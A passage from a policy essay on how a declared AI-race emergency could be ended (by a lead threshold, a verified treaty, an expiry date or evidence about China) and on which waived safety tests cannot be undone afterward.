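| Rival not racing | Partly | Intelligence agencies and outside reviewers | Uncertain |

If the emergency is meant to last until someone reaches superintelligence, its end would be hard to identify because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. The company best placed to know would also have the most to gain from the answer. Its executives might announce superintelligence early to attract investors, or deny it to avoid new rules.

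Even an undisputed winner might not stop racing. The United States won the race to build an atomic bomb in 1945, but Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb only five months after the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949. If a Chinese laboratory were three months behind an American superintelligence, American officials would probably say that the most dangerous part of the emergency had just begun. They could be right if the American system were under control and could keep its lead. But in that case coming first would not have ended the emergency, and officials should not have promised that it would.

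The emergency might end when the lead in AI reaches a fixed length, such as the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted or something shorter. Outsiders can estimate the lead only from public models, and it grows or shrinks with each release. To prevent arguments over whether the target has been met, officials could require a 12-month lead on two independent measures, sustained for six months.

The greater difficulty is that slowing down shrinks the lead. If the United States stopped racing once it was 12 months ahead and the gap then fell to 11, its own rule would require it to start again. It could avoid this with a lower threshold for restarting, such as six months. But Trump has treated the American lead as a reason not to slow down. And if Washington and Beijing each promised to stop once it was a year ahead, at most one of them could ever keep the promise, and the other would remain in an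 emergency because its rival was a year ahead.

**A verified treaty** is the best of the five end points if it is available, because both countries can reach it together. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a selfish reason to want one. Inspectors would supply evidence, so neither government would have to take the other's word, and the treaty could specify which safeguards each side must restore and by when.

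Nobody can yet verify compliance with such a treaty, so a government could promise to stop racing once one existed and then make no effort to get one. To make the promise credible, it would have to fund verification research and keep negotiating during the emergency, much as Walzer expected nuclear states to keep looking for a way out of deterrence.

An emergency could end on a set date. Anyone can see when the date arrives, but its effect depends on what happens next. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can continue an emergency each year by signing a notice, so the yearly deadline has ended very few. Dates work better when legislators have to act to extend the powers. Members of both parties have proposed this in the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024,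 but according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the full House never voted on it. Somin (2026) was still calling for reform in November 2026, in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*.

Others would allow more time. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes a two-year limit on any emergency a president declares. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests a limit of four to five years on laws that Congress passes in response to a crisis, which would force a debate about whether the crisis was continuing.

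The length of these periods matters more when the technology moves as fast as AI. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI systems could handle tasks about 100 times as long after two years, and about 10,000 times as long after four. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, but a government that waived a safety test for four years would be waiving it for systems it could not foresee. Thirty days is about a quarter of the doubling time, so legislators could still be judging roughly the same technology as the month before.

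A supporter of racing can object that the emergency might expire just as a rival was about to overtake. Legislators could then vote to extend it, and good evidence of the danger ought to persuade a majority. They might also extend it every month without reading the evidence, as presidents have done every year with other emergencies. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each extension would make that harder.

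An AI emergency could end with evidence that the rival is not racing. This end point is the closest to the reason for the emergency, since a race to beat China makes little sense if China is not trying to win. The Manhattan Project reached this point in November 1944 and continued anyway. American analysts cannot walk into laboratories in Beijing and read the scientists' papers, as the Alsos team could in German laboratories, and they can never prove that no secret project exists.

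Officials can look for signs that an emergency is unlikely, such as Chinese laboratories still publishing their best models. They could agree on the signs beforehand and have reviewers from outside the program check them every few months. By this standard, there would be no emergency in late 2026. If the signs changed, officials could ask for emergency powers then.

The best limit on an emergency would combine an expiry date with evidence about the rival. A waiver of a safety test would expire every month or two unless officials showed legislators what China had done to justify keeping it. This would force a regular decision, though not necessarily a good one, whereas EO 14105 continues from year to year without anyone having to show that the danger has changed.

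### What remains after the emergency

Even ending an emergency at the right time cannot undo everything done during it. When an emergency ends in the United States, the special powers stop, but under the U.S. Code the actions officials completed while it was in force remain valid. The government can unfreeze a bank account, but if officials let a company publish the parameters of a dangerous model without tests, people all over the world will have copies that the government cannot recall by requiring tests again.

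Argentina could restore its gas investors' rights after its financial crisis, and Britain could have stopped bombing cities in 1942. Officials in an AI race should be much slower to waive a safeguard if they could not repair the results later. If they run an untested model inside a sealed laboratory for a month, they can end the risk by switching it off, as long as the seal holds. Releasing the same model to the public may create a risk that lasts long after the emergency.
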